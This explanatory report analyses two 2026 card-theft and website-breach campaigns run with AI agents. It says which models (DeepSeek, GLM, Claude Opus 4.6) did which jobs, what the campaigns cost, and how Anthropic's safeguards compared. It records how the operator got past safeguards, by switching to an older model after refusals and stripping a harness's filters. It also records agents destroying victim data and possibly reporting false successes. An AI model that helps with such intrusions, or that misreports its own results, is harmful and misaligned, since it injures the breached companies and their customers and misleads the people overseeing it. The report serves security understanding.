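# DeepSeek, Kimi and an older Claude model in the 2026 website breaches by a Chinese-speaking hacker

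## The two reported hacking campaigns and the terms needed to follow them

On 22 September and 19 October 2026, two security companies published separate accounts of Chinese-speaking criminals who used AI agents to break into company websites. *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers* (Sela, 2026), from the Israeli firm Gambit Security, described a campaign of card theft that had begun in July. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), from NorForge, described a larger wave of break-ins, and Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) identified some of the victims. The two companies' reports have much in common, and news coverage often conflates them, but nobody appears to have shown publicly that one person was behind both campaigns.

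The operator in the September report used several AI models. Models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, did most of the searching and breaking in. The operator steered the work by hand using Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the American company Anthropic, after newer models had refused. DeepSeek also appears in the October evidence, but it is much less clear whether any Claude model does. The mix matters because the models have different safeguards, controlled by different companies, and because refusals from some models did not end the September campaign.

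### Models, harnesses and safeguards

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its behaviour. A model cannot open a web page or break into a server on its own. An agent harness is software that gives the model a goal and a set of tools, carries out the action the model selects, returns the result and prompts it for the next step, in a loop that can run for hours. The model and harness together make up an AI agent. The operator is the human who gives the agents their targets and goals.

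A user can change the model without changing the harness, which causes much of the confusion about these cases. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and Claude Code, a harness for programming, but Claude Code can also run with another company's model. Evidence that a hacker ran Claude Code therefore doesn't show that a Claude model was used in the hacking.

A hosted model runs on a company's servers and customers use it over the internet, so the company can monitor their use and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, three model families from Chinese companies, include open-weight models. Many users rent the largest open-weight models from a host because running them requires expensive hardware. An attacker who used an open-weight model may therefore have downloaded it or used it through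 a host.

A superseded model is one that its developer still offers after releasing newer ones, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. A model gateway is a service that lets customers use models from many companies through one account. The September operator bought access through the gateway OpenRouter.

Three kinds of safeguard come up repeatedly in these cases:

- **Trained refusal** is a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests. The developer puts it there during training, and it sits in the parameters, so every copy of the model has it. With an open-weight model, though, the developer's control ends at the download: whoever holds a copy can retrain it.
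- **A misuse classifier** is a separate system that scans what goes into a model and what comes out, and can block or flag it. It belongs to the company whose servers run the model. Somebody who runs a private copy has no such system unless they choose to install one.
- **Account enforcement** is the work of identifying abusive customers and suspending or banning them. It falls to whoever holds the customer's account, which may be the model's developer, another hosting company or a gateway.

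Some harnesses also contain content filters. These are the weakest safeguards when the harness is open source, because the user controls the code. Sela found that the September operator had added a component to one harness to remove its filters.

If one model refuses an attacker's request or one provider bans the attacker, they can try another model or provider. This is called substitution, and much of the argument about safeguards depends on how easy it is.

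### The September report

Gambit's threat intelligence team recovered the operator's staging server, where an attacker keeps tools and collects stolen material, and reconstructed the campaign from its contents. The activity went back to July 2026 and was still going on when Sela, who directs the team, published what he called an interim report on 22 September.

Its most detailed figures cover 10 to 15 September, when the operator launched 105 attack projects and the agents compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". The attacker took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies and installed skimmers, scripts that copy card details as shoppers enter them, on the websites of five. Sela reports only some level of access at others, which he does not name. They include a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline, a large industrial supplies distributor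 and an online fashion retailer. He adds that the campaign had affected at least tens of other companies since July.

In at least one breach, the agent went beyond theft and destroyed the victim's data when it ran a cleanup routine meant to remove traces of the intrusion. Sela found instructions in the operator's playbook that could lead to this, so the destruction was foreseeable and may not have been an accident.

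Three open-source harnesses did the work:

- **Strix** searches websites for vulnerabilities.
- **Cairn** takes a target and an objective and works towards a break-in until it succeeds, runs out of time or somebody stops it.
- **Hermes** is a general-purpose agent with a lasting memory, which the operator used as a console for launching jobs, steering them and doing some of the hacking directly.

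In the last nine days of August, the operator ran Strix 146 times against 138 hosts. The runs totaled 633 hours of scanning within 195 hours of clock time, an average of just over three scans at once. Cairn used some of the resulting reports as starting points for break-ins. The agents' successful break-ins usually took less than a day, and often a few hours.

Sela describes all this as running "almost entirely unattended". The logs support that description in terms of effort per victim, but they also show that the operator was often involved, typing 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions. Most were short instructions in Chinese to start on a target or take a general next step, and Sela counts only a few per target. The operator handed over the labour and many of the technical choices, but still decided whom to attack and what to do once inside.

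Sela puts the number of victims at at least 27 companies, a figure that comes from the people who had the server. In October, Reuters reported 25 companies and the same 600,000 card records, in the version of its story printed as Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Neither explains the difference. The counts also differed for an earlier Gambit investigation of a ransomware gang. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* records ten target organisations in Gambit's account and at least seven confirmed breaches in Reuters' own. Reuters may apply a stricter test of what counts as a breach, though that is a guess, and the difference of two companies changes little.

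### The October report

The second investigation grew out of the first. Snorre Fagerland, NorForge's principal threat researcher, who signs his report with his first name only, had read Gambit's account and noticed that harnesses of this kind often come with web-based control panels, which users tend to leave unsecured. He says he searched for such panels with Shodan and Censys, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet rather than web pages. Fadda (2026), in *Dentro Cairn*, an Italian account of the case, instead writes that Fagerland found the panels by chance. Most of the panels he found required a login, but a fair number did not, and Cairn's were among the most neglected.

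Snorre Fagerland began finding the panels around 2 October. Some were empty, and others belonged to legitimate security testers who had left their clients' weaknesses exposed. Excluding those, he found more than 20 that he judged likely to be malicious. Their operators all seemed to be seeking money. He saw no obvious state-sponsored activity, but he notes that state hackers presumably know how to secure their panels.

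Each task in Cairn is a project with a starting point and a goal that the operator defines in advance. The agents work towards the goal in cycles, recording each discovery as a "fact" and each decision about what to do next as an "intent". They post the facts to a shared blackboard that every agent on the project can read, and the operator can add hints to it. An outsider can therefore see on an open panel the target, the goal, the route the agents took and whether they recorded the goal as met. Fagerland calls Cairn a general problem-solving engine that people happen to use for breaking into systems, and its author, who goes by le1xia0, says much the same.

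Fagerland grouped the panels into a handful of clusters by their targets, language and instructions. The busiest by far, which he labelled AIA0001, used Chinese and comprised 14 panels with more than 1,100 attack projects, aimed mostly at organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. It seemed to be seeking lasting access to online shops and payment systems in order to make money from them later. Much of the task-setting also looked automated.

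Reuters describes this cluster as the work of one Chinese-speaking hacker. Fagerland's report refers to both an actor and a group, and calls the 14 panels "likely associated" with it. He expresses high confidence that the activity was malicious, not that one person was behind it, so the single hacker in the headlines is a simplification.

According to the fuller Reuters account, as published in Claims Journal, the hacker started on 25 September and targeted e-commerce websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By the end of the week before publication, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at sites belonging to more than 100 companies. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours.

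Fagerland had withheld the victims' names, but Reuters identified them by independently reviewing the hacker's Cairn activity. It named the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Their replies suggest that the word "breach" covers a wide range of incidents. Deere told Reuters that it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hack affected a standalone site that carried only product support information. Cummins said it was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website run by an outside vendor. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, and the other companies on the list did not respond.

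The largest substantive difference between the two campaigns is the evidence of data theft. In September, a security firm had stolen card records from the attacker's own server. There was good evidence that the hacker got in during the October campaign, but no comparable evidence of what followed, and Reuters could not determine how much data, if any, was taken.

| | September report | October report |
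|---|---|---|
| Finder | Gambit Security | NorForge |
| Published | 22 September 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Campaign | From July 2026, still active at publication | From 25 September 2026, still active in mid-October |
| Main evidence | The operator's staging server, with stolen data, tools and logs | Control panels left open on the internet, with some direct checks of victims' sites |
| Scale | 105 attack projects in six days; at least 27 companies compromised | More than 1,200 sites attempted; more than 100 companies breached |
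| Known losses | At least 600,000 card records; skimmers on five sites | Data theft not established |
| Harnesses | Strix, Cairn, Hermes | Cairn, apparently with Claude Code |
| Models named | DeepSeek v4 Pro and v4.1 Flash, GLM 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash; no Claude model identified |

NorForge found the breaches at more than 100 companies, and Reuters identified victims. Statements that Gambit reported those breaches are wrong. Gambit's count was 27, in a different campaign that it had described almost a month earlier. The mistake is easy to make because NorForge's report opens by crediting Gambit's, and the Reuters story mentions both cases. The 600,000 card records belong only to the September campaign. Another hacker Fagerland watched through open panels, not the Chinese-speaking one, also stole a large amount of card data.

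*Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) makes a smaller slip in its headline by calling the hacker Chinese, whereas Fagerland and Reuters said Chinese-speaking. The panels show what language the instructions were written in, but not the writer's nationality or where they live.

### Did one operator run both campaigns?

There is a decent circumstantial case that the same attacker was behind both campaigns. In each, the attacker wrote in Chinese, ran Cairn and targeted online shops for money. Sela reports that the September operator used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in the Cairn attacks. Fadda notes that one agent's name on the October panels combines Claude Code with that model, and another's refers to OpenRouter, the gateway the September operator used.

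The dates also fit. Gambit had taken steps to get the infrastructure it found shut down, and it published on 22 September. The second campaign began three days later. A criminal who had lost one server and was setting up replacements could produce that sequence.

Two hackers with no connection to each other might both use Cairn and DeepSeek's models to attack online shops. Cairn is free and open to anyone, and the panels alone revealed several unconnected users. DeepSeek's models are popular and cheap, and online shops are a source of card numbers. These choices would appeal to any criminal with a small budget, so they are weak evidence that one person ran both campaigns.

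Another case from the same summer suggests that a shared language and similar tools are poor evidence of an attacker's identity. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker with the aliases knaithe and KnYuan, who ran DeepSeek through Hermes to find targets and launch attacks without human intervention. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates that research to 30 July and traces the discovery to a misconfigured copy of Hermes that had exposed the attacker's operation. The case shares its language and family of models with the other two, and it also involves one of the September operator's three harnesses and carelessness much like that of the October panels. Even so, nothing in Unit 42's findings suggests that one person was behind all three cases.

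Neither investigation attributed both campaigns to the same operator when presenting its findings. Snorre Fagerland credits Gambit's report as the lead that sent him searching for open panels, and he gives his Chinese-language cluster its own label. Reuters, in the Claims Journal version, mentions the September spree as another example of criminals using AI agents, alongside a case involving Russian-speaking extortionists. None of this rules out a single operator, but a writer who merges the two campaigns is adding a claim of their own.

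Better evidence on whether the two campaigns had the same operator could well exist. Gambit has the contents of a server, including logs and a record of the operator's OpenRouter balance. The panels that NorForge examined were full of credentials, and one exposed full access to the machine where an attacker stored stolen data. An account key or server address found in both collections would be much stronger evidence than similar choices of software. Until somebody publishes such a match, it is sensible to treat the operators as separate and keep the evidence about each apart. The argument about safeguards therefore cannot use the September operator's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 to fill the gaps in what is known about October.

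### How far to trust the logs

Both reports depend in part on records that AI agents wrote about their own work. Language models make mistakes, and an agent told to reach a goal may report that it has done so when it has not. A log contains both the raw exchange with the target, such as a server's response to a command or a list of files, and the agent's own summary of what the exchange meant. The raw exchange is hard to get wrong, but the summary can be wrong even when the exchange it is based on is authentic.

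Sela writes that Gambit drew on three sources: material on the staging server, including the stolen data; compromises that the team confirmed on live websites or in the records of web scanners; and the logs, together with the agents' claims. He concedes that the agents' claims may be inaccurate, but says the team used them because it could check a substantial part of them against the other two sources, and those held up. Where it could not check a claim this way, the team relied on the claim together with process logs, such as success responses from a server. He says there may still be a few errors, and he thinks the campaign was larger than his figures indicate.

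That procedure is reasonable but has one weakness. The easiest claims to check are those about the most complete break-ins, which left evidence such as a file of card numbers or a skimmer on a checkout page. Partial access to an internal system leaves much less to find, and it is where an agent could most easily wrongly report success. The accuracy of the first group of claims makes the second more credible but does not confirm it. The 600,000 card records and the five skimmers are therefore about as well supported as such findings get, while the total of 27 companies is somewhat less certain.

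Of the 105 projects from 10 to 15 September, 57 had been deleted, leaving 48 available for analysis. Any successes recorded only in the deleted projects are missing from the count of "at least 27", which is one reason that 27 is a minimum and that dividing it by 105 would not give a reliable success rate.

NorForge's Fagerland could watch attacks in progress, but he saw them through control panels, which hold only what the agents recorded. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), the NorForge researchers also directly verified examples of compromise, including access tools on the attacked sites. They put the success rate at about 10%, but cautioned that different groups used different criteria for a completed operation. The round numbers for the Chinese-speaking hacker, more than 100 companies out of more than 1,200 sites, give a rate of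 about 8%, close to the researchers' estimate.

A project marked as complete is one in which the agents recorded reaching the operator's goal. In this campaign the goal was access, so the mark does not show whether anything was stolen. The panels also contained hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets from the attacks, but an automated tool classified only 11% of them as valid. Some of the others may have expired, never worked, or been of a type the tool could not test.

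Outside confirmation for October comes mainly from the victims. Of more than 100 companies, Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents to Reuters, and Cummins was looking into one. The silence of the rest is little reason to doubt that they were breached, since a company that has just learned of a break-in from a reporter has good reason to say nothing, and some may not have known. But for most companies on the list, the public evidence is still the agents' own record, supported by NorForge's spot checks and by the responses of the companies that did answer, which gave Reuters little reason to think the panels were wrong.

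## Which model did which job, and why it was chosen

The operator in the September report used different models for different stages of the work. Sela matches four models to the three harnesses but gives a reason for only one choice.

| Model | Developer | Harness | Job | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | Hermes | Launching and steering attacks; some direct hacking | Newer models refused |
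| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Strix | Searching sites for weaknesses, at first | None |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Strix | Searching sites for weaknesses, later on | None |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Cairn | Breaking in | None |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the model the operator dealt with directly. All 1,951 typed prompts went into Hermes, an average of seven or eight per session. The operator's copy of Hermes had 121 "skills" (stored instructions for particular tasks), of which 78 were for attacks. In the prompts that Sela reproduces, the operator tells the agent to read a vulnerability report and act on it, to look harder at one part of a site, or to remove traces after a break-in. Claude therefore did some of the hacking as well as passing jobs to the other harnesses.

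DeepSeek v4.1 Flash worked with much less supervision, in Cairn runs that could last for hours. In one completed project, the agents took about ten steps to get from a login page to control of the company's blog server. "Flash" usually means the smaller, cheaper version of a model and "Pro" the larger one, so the operator seems to have given some of the most technically complex work to the cheapest of the four models.

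Sela counted at least 27 companies compromised between 10 and 15 September. These breaches would be hard to divide among the models because the harnesses passed work to one another, so three models might contribute to one theft.

The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use Chinese AI models to steal over half million credit cards* describes Hermes but doesn't mention that it ran on Claude, the model the operator used most directly.

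### What Reuters' wording says about October

There is no comparable breakdown for the October campaign. Reuters, in the Claims Journal version, wrote that the campaign "appeared to be using a mixture of China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code". DeepSeek is a family of models and Claude Code is a harness, so the hacker may have run a DeepSeek model inside Claude Code, or may have used DeepSeek for some tasks and a Claude model for others.

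Fadda noted an agent name on the panels that combines Claude Code and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, which favours the first arrangement. The name is only a label, though, and another agent could have run on a different model. The campaign's low cost also favours the first arrangement, because it makes heavy use of an expensive model unlikely. DeepSeek probably did most of the work in October, and possibly all of it.

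### Was Kimi involved?

The claim that Kimi took part in the September campaign comes from news coverage. On 25 September, three days after Gambit published, the Ukrainian article *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (InternetUA, 2026) reported that the attacker's agents ran on DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude Opus 4.6, and attributed this to the researchers. It says the agents helped to find vulnerabilities, gain access and plant malicious code, but doesn't specify what Kimi did. It cites another website, borgexpert.com, as its source.

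Sela does not mention Kimi in his account of which model ran in which harness. Two news stories that draw on his report also omit it. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) lists the same four models as the table above, and The Jerusalem Post names GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro as the models used for the scanning.

Much of the rest of the Ukrainian item is accurate, so it is hard to dismiss as careless. It gives the correct number of compromised companies and the correct range of costs. It also reports skimmers on 19 confirmed websites and a connection to more than 100 others. Constantin gives nearly the same figures, which are higher than the five sites in the opening summary of Gambit's report. InternetUA also reports a remark from the internet company Cloudflare that the attacker was still creating new servers. Whoever wrote the original story may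 have had Gambit's fuller findings or spoken to people involved, and could have learned about Kimi that way.

A mix-up seems more likely. Gambit's account lists three model families, DeepSeek, GLM and Claude, while InternetUA's lists Kimi instead of GLM. Someone rewriting the story could easily have confused one Chinese model with another. Alternatively, the operator may have tried Kimi briefly, since switching models on OpenRouter only requires changing a setting, and Gambit may have thought the trial too minor to include.

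Criminals use models from Moonshot AI, whose main family is Kimi. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes a separate campaign in which a group called CyberCartel attacked more than 400 Latin American financial targets with agents running on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot. That campaign doesn't show which models the card thief used.

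Kimi's role in the September campaign is therefore undocumented, and it may not have had one. DeepSeek is the only Chinese model family that Reuters names for October. OpenRouter's records of the September operator's account should show whether the operator used Kimi, because the gateway has to identify the model a customer is using in order to charge for it.

### What the campaigns cost

Gambit recovered a record of the September operator's OpenRouter account from 25 August. It showed that the account had spent $7,005.71 over four weeks, or about $1,750 a week. According to Sela, the agents' logs show about twice as many model calls per day over the next three weeks. If each call cost the same as before, those three weeks cost about $10,500 and the whole campaign about $17,500. Sela's own estimate is between $12,000 and $18,000.

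The true figure can be near the bottom of that range only if the later calls cost less than half as much each as the earlier ones. That could have happened if the operator was moving work to cheaper models. The Cairn attacks of 10 to 15 September, which used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, fell within those three weeks.

| | Cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **September report** | | |
| Four weeks to 25 August | $7,005.71 | Operator's OpenRouter account |
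| Whole campaign | $12,000–18,000 | Sela's estimate |
| One completed scan | $25.46 on average | Operator's review of 101 scans |
| One compromised company, 10–15 September | Roughly $50–115 | Calculated from Sela's estimate |
| **October report** | | |
| Whole campaign, to mid-October | About $5,000 | Fagerland's estimate |
| One attempted site | About $4 | $5,000 divided by 1,200 |
| One breached company | About $50 | $5,000 divided by 100 |

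The most widely repeated figure, $25, comes from the operator's cost review of 101 completed scans, which cost from $3.13 to $79.31 each. The headline of Gambit's report gives it as the price of a target, and The Jerusalem Post gives it as the price of an attack. But a scan looks for weaknesses, and many scans don't lead to a break-in, so a successful break-in costs more than $25.

Sela's range implies that the operator was spending between about $1,700 and $3,700 a week by September. Six days at that rate would cost between $1,400 and $3,100. The agents compromised at least 27 companies in the six days from 10 September, which works out to between $50 and $115 each. This rough estimate assumes that spending was even from day to day and leaves out the money spent earlier on scanning those victims. Still, it puts the September figure close to the $50 per successful hack that Fagerland estimated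 for October, according to Claims Journal.

The campaign yielded at least 600,000 card records, so the operator paid two or three cents in September model fees for each. These figures leave out servers, other tools and the operator's time, and InternetUA cautions that the cost per company may not cover everything the attacker spent on preparation and infrastructure. Even if the other expenses were several times larger than the model fees, the campaign would have been cheap for the number of records it stole.

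The campaigns differ more in cost per attempt than in cost per breach. An average scan in the September campaign cost about six times as much as an average attempt in October. These figures measure different work, because Strix was running in its "deep" mode and producing reports, while the October agents were trying to break in. The models probably differed too. Strix used GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, while the one model named on the October panels is DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, which is cheaper.

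The cost of running Strix can vary widely. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November case, uncovered by the security company SOCRadar, in which the operator also ran Strix through OpenRouter. In that case, 24 of the runs cost $75.77 in total, or a little over $3 each. This is about an eighth of the September average for Strix runs through OpenRouter, so the choice of model and the length of the run must account for much of the cost.

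Faisal also reports that the November scans used 7.44 billion tokens over 28 runs. Hosts charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. If the 24 runs with a known cost were typical, the operator paid about one cent per million tokens. The rate was probably so low because an agent sends much of its history back to the model at every step, and hosts commonly give a steep discount on text they have just processed. List prices for new text are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker pays.

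### Why the operator used Claude Opus 4.6

The only documented reason for any of the choices is Sela's bracketed remark that Hermes used Opus 4.6 "after newer models refused its requests". He doesn't name the newer models there. He seems to mean later versions of Claude, but they could also have included other companies' models, since the operator could reach those through the same account.

The refusals explain why the operator went to an older Claude model rather than a newer one, but not why the operator chose Claude, which is made by an American company, over DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models were available on the same gateway and were already breaking into websites in Cairn, so an operator who only wanted a model that would comply could have used one of them in Hermes too.

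The most likely explanation is that the operator thought Claude was better at this job. Hermes needed a model that could take a short, vague instruction, read a long technical report and work out what to do next. The operator tried newer Claude models first and, when those refused, moved to Opus 4.6, which was evidently good enough. This suggests the operator wanted the most capable model that would do the work.

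Habit could also explain it. If the operator had already set up Hermes to use Claude, switching to the previous version would have taken less effort than testing a different company's model. Nothing published so far rules this out, and both explanations could be true.

Claude's higher price per token was probably less of an obstacle in Hermes than it would have been in Strix or Cairn, because Hermes did a smaller share of the work. The operator used Hermes in sessions, when there was something to decide or follow up, while Strix and Cairn ran many jobs for hours at a time. Sela's totals don't divide the spending by model, so Claude's share of the $7,005.71 is unknown.

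### Why the operator used DeepSeek and GLM

The reasons for choosing the Chinese models are all inferred. The best outside evidence comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company that studies Chinese hacking groups and reported on their use of AI in August 2026. It found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. According to *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and can be customised. *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026), a Japanese summary of the findings from BigGo ファイナンス, also cites low running costs and comparatively weak restrictions on cybersecurity work.

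TeamT5 identified three groups, Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi, that had used AI in particular campaigns. These groups are state-affiliated, whereas the operator in the September report was a criminal after money. TeamT5's researchers also told Bloomberg that they couldn't always tell which model a group had used. Their findings suggest plausible reasons for choosing a model, but each has to be checked against what Gambit found on the server.

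**Price** is the explanation that fits best. The operator kept a review of what each scan cost, so we know they considered cost. They also used the model labelled "Flash" for the long unattended runs in Cairn, which would need many calls. Hale (2026), in *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek*, reported in June that American technology companies were moving to DeepSeek as their bills for American models rose, and described its models as lighter, cheaper and more flexible. A criminal who wants to scan hundreds of websites has the same reason to switch as a company with a large volume of routine work.

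Price might also explain why the operator switched Strix from GLM 5.2 to DeepSeek v4 Pro, but this is more speculative. The scans in the operator's review varied in cost by a factor of 25. Some of that variation may have come from the change of model, but it may equally have come from the targets, since larger websites take longer to scan. The operator could also have switched because DeepSeek found more weaknesses, or because GLM was unavailable for a time.

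The models needed enough **capability** to break into real companies, and the results show that they had it. But there is no sign that the operator chose DeepSeek for Cairn because it was the best model for hacking. If the operator had wanted the strongest available model for break-ins, they would probably have tried Claude in that role too, since they were already using it in Hermes. For work on this scale, a cheaper model that succeeds less often can be better value, because the agents can try more sites. In the October campaign, more than nine in ten attempted sites yielded no recorded breach, yet the cost per success was still about $50.

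**Permissiveness** is harder to establish as a reason, though people tend to assume it. The only refusals Sela mentions concern the choice of model for Hermes. He reports none from GLM or DeepSeek, which may mean that they complied readily, or that they sometimes refused and the harness carried on. The operator also didn't have to use Chinese models for hacking, because Opus 4.6 was hacking websites too.

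A better argument for permissiveness is that refusals do more harm when nobody is supervising. If a model refuses during a session with a human, the human can decide what to do next. If it refuses during an unattended run, the job may stall and the money spent on it may be wasted. An operator who ran three scans at once for days would therefore care more about occasional refusals in Strix and Cairn than in Hermes, and would want a readily compliant model for the jobs that DeepSeek and GLM did. This is a guess about the operator's motives, but it explains the division of labour about as well as price does, and both reasons would have led to the same choice of models.

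**Language** explains very little about the choice of models. The operator wrote in Chinese, but typed almost all of it into Hermes, which ran on Claude. Strix and Cairn needed far less conversation with a human. If language had been important to the choice, the operator would have run Hermes on a Chinese model and used Claude for the other two.

All four models were on OpenRouter, so availability doesn't explain which model got which job either, though it helps to explain why the operator used a mixture.

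The use of a gateway also weakens one of TeamT5's reasons, customisation. Customising a model means retraining a downloaded copy, but the September operator rented access to hosted models and is known to have customised only a harness. Open weights may still have helped indirectly, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

### Why the operator might have passed over Kimi

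No use of Kimi has been confirmed, and its apparent absence is a little surprising. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the same month that the campaign described in the September report began. Fortune's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) called K3 the largest open-source model ever released, and reported Moonshot's promise that it would perform close to the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An operator willing to try new models could have used it for almost the whole campaign.

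Kimi K3's size may have counted against it, since larger models generally cost more to run and this operator gave the heaviest workload to a small one. Kimi K3 was also worse at hacking than Moonshot's general claims might suggest. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% overall in a test of cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

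That result is a reason to prefer an American model to Kimi, which fits the operator's use of Claude in Hermes. It is not a reason to prefer DeepSeek or GLM unless they did better on the same test. If the operator did leave Kimi out, the cost of running it at high volume explains the choice more convincingly than its score does, because the operator had already shown with DeepSeek v4.1 Flash that most of the work didn't need the strongest model.

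## Why an older Claude model stayed useful to the attacker

The operator in the September report steered the attacks with Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had released three newer Opus models by then. Anthropic was still selling Opus 4.6 and had not retired it, which would have made requests to it fail. The model was also not restricted to customers Anthropic had approved, unlike the company's Claude Mythos models.

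Anthropic can monitor how customers use an older Claude model, add safeguards around it or stop selling it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies people have downloaded. The safeguards around Opus 4.6 in the summer of 2026 were therefore largely Anthropic's choice.

### Opus 4.6 and its successors

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. Opus 4.7 followed about ten weeks later, on 16 April (Bathgate, *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*).

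| Model | Released in 2026 | Main change in cyber safeguards | Earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Early February | New detection of misuse; real-time blocking optional | 5 February 2027 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Automatic blocking of risky requests | 16 April 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Better at refusing malicious requests | 28 May 2027 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Blocking continued | 24 July 2027 |

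Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classes models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired, and does not use the term "superseded". Opus 4.6 was active, which the document defines as "fully supported and recommended for use". An early-2026 version of the document gave Opus 4.6's earliest retirement date as 5 February 2027, and the model with that date was still active in November. Two months after Gambit published its findings, Anthropic therefore still recommended the model that the operator had turned to when newer ones refused.

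Other companies also sell Opus 4.6. Google Cloud gives the same earliest retirement date as Anthropic, but GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would drop the model from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September. The removal took effect in the middle of the September operator's campaign but didn't affect it, because the operator bought access through OpenRouter.

### What Anthropic knew about Opus 4.6

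Training determines both a model's skill at hacking and its tendency to refuse. Anthropic could train Opus 4.6 further, but that would probably change its other behaviour too, and customers who had tested their software against the old version would in effect have a new model. Such changes usually come with the next release.

A provider can add other safeguards at any time to any model it runs on its own servers. One misuse classifier can work with many models. A probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity as it works, has to be fitted to each model but doesn't change how the model behaves. The provider can also add standing instructions to each conversation, but only in software it controls.

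Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested how well it could hack and how often it refused to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a score of about 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, with 30 tries at each. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, it scored 66% with one try. It also solved all 13 website-hacking challenges for which Anthropic reported a result. Anthropic rated most of the challenges in that set as easy, but a card thief with hundreds of possible targets can concentrate on the sites that are easiest to hack.

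Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of the company's existing cyber tests. It also described the risk of unsophisticated criminals using AI to attack large numbers of poorly defended targets, much as in the September campaign. But its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which models need stronger protection, had no threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic said it was adding new safeguards, including probes, but it said only that it "may choose" to block malicious traffic in real time.

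The refusal results varied a good deal with the test:

| Test of Opus 4.6 | Share refused |
|---|---|
| 150 malicious coding requests | 99.3% |
| 112 malicious computer-use tasks, two runs each | 88.34% |
| 49 malicious prompts in Claude Code, ten runs each | 83.2% |
| The same Claude Code prompts, with instructions added by Anthropic | 99.59% |

With the added instructions, Opus 4.6 failed to refuse two of 490 malicious prompts in Claude Code, down from about 82. But those instructions are part of Claude Code, and the September operator ran the model in Hermes, which has its own. The 83.2% refusal rate without the added instructions is therefore a better guide to what the operator encountered than the 99.59% rate with them. It is still a rough guide, because the operator's requests were different from the ones Anthropic tested.

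Many of the attacker's prompts would have been hard to classify. Alongside the malicious prompts in its test, Anthropic ran 61 that were harmless or "dual-use", meaning useful to either an attacker or a defender, and counted it as a success when the model helped. Examples include testing websites for vulnerabilities and analysing data from a penetration test, an attack that a company commissions on itself to find its weaknesses. Some of the prompts that Sela reproduces could have come from a hired tester, and helping with those would have been correct by the standard of Anthropic's test.

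That excuse doesn't cover the whole campaign. The operator also asked whether planted code would stand out and told the agent to clear traces from a victim's system. Legitimate testers rarely need either, and a model that had seen the earlier steps had good reason to stop.

### What the later models gained

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it said it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability specifically. It also added safeguards that automatically detect and block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cyber use, to test them before any broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

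The effect of the training is hard to see in the available scores. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, according to a personal blog by jcmunera, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7's score is higher than the 66% Anthropic first reported for Opus 4.6, though a change in test settings can move such a score by several points. Anthropic described the two Opus models as having similar safety profiles on willingness to help with misuse. The clearest improvement was therefore the automatic blocking, which is separate from the model.

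Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reported that the new model was somewhat better at hacking than Opus 4.7 with safeguards off and about equal with them on. It was also better at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in longer conversations about harmful subjects. Blocking was stricter for Claude Fable 5, which belongs to a more powerful line. Anthropic set its classifiers to stop hacking and penetration testing by default, and accepted that they would block more harmless requests than on earlier models.

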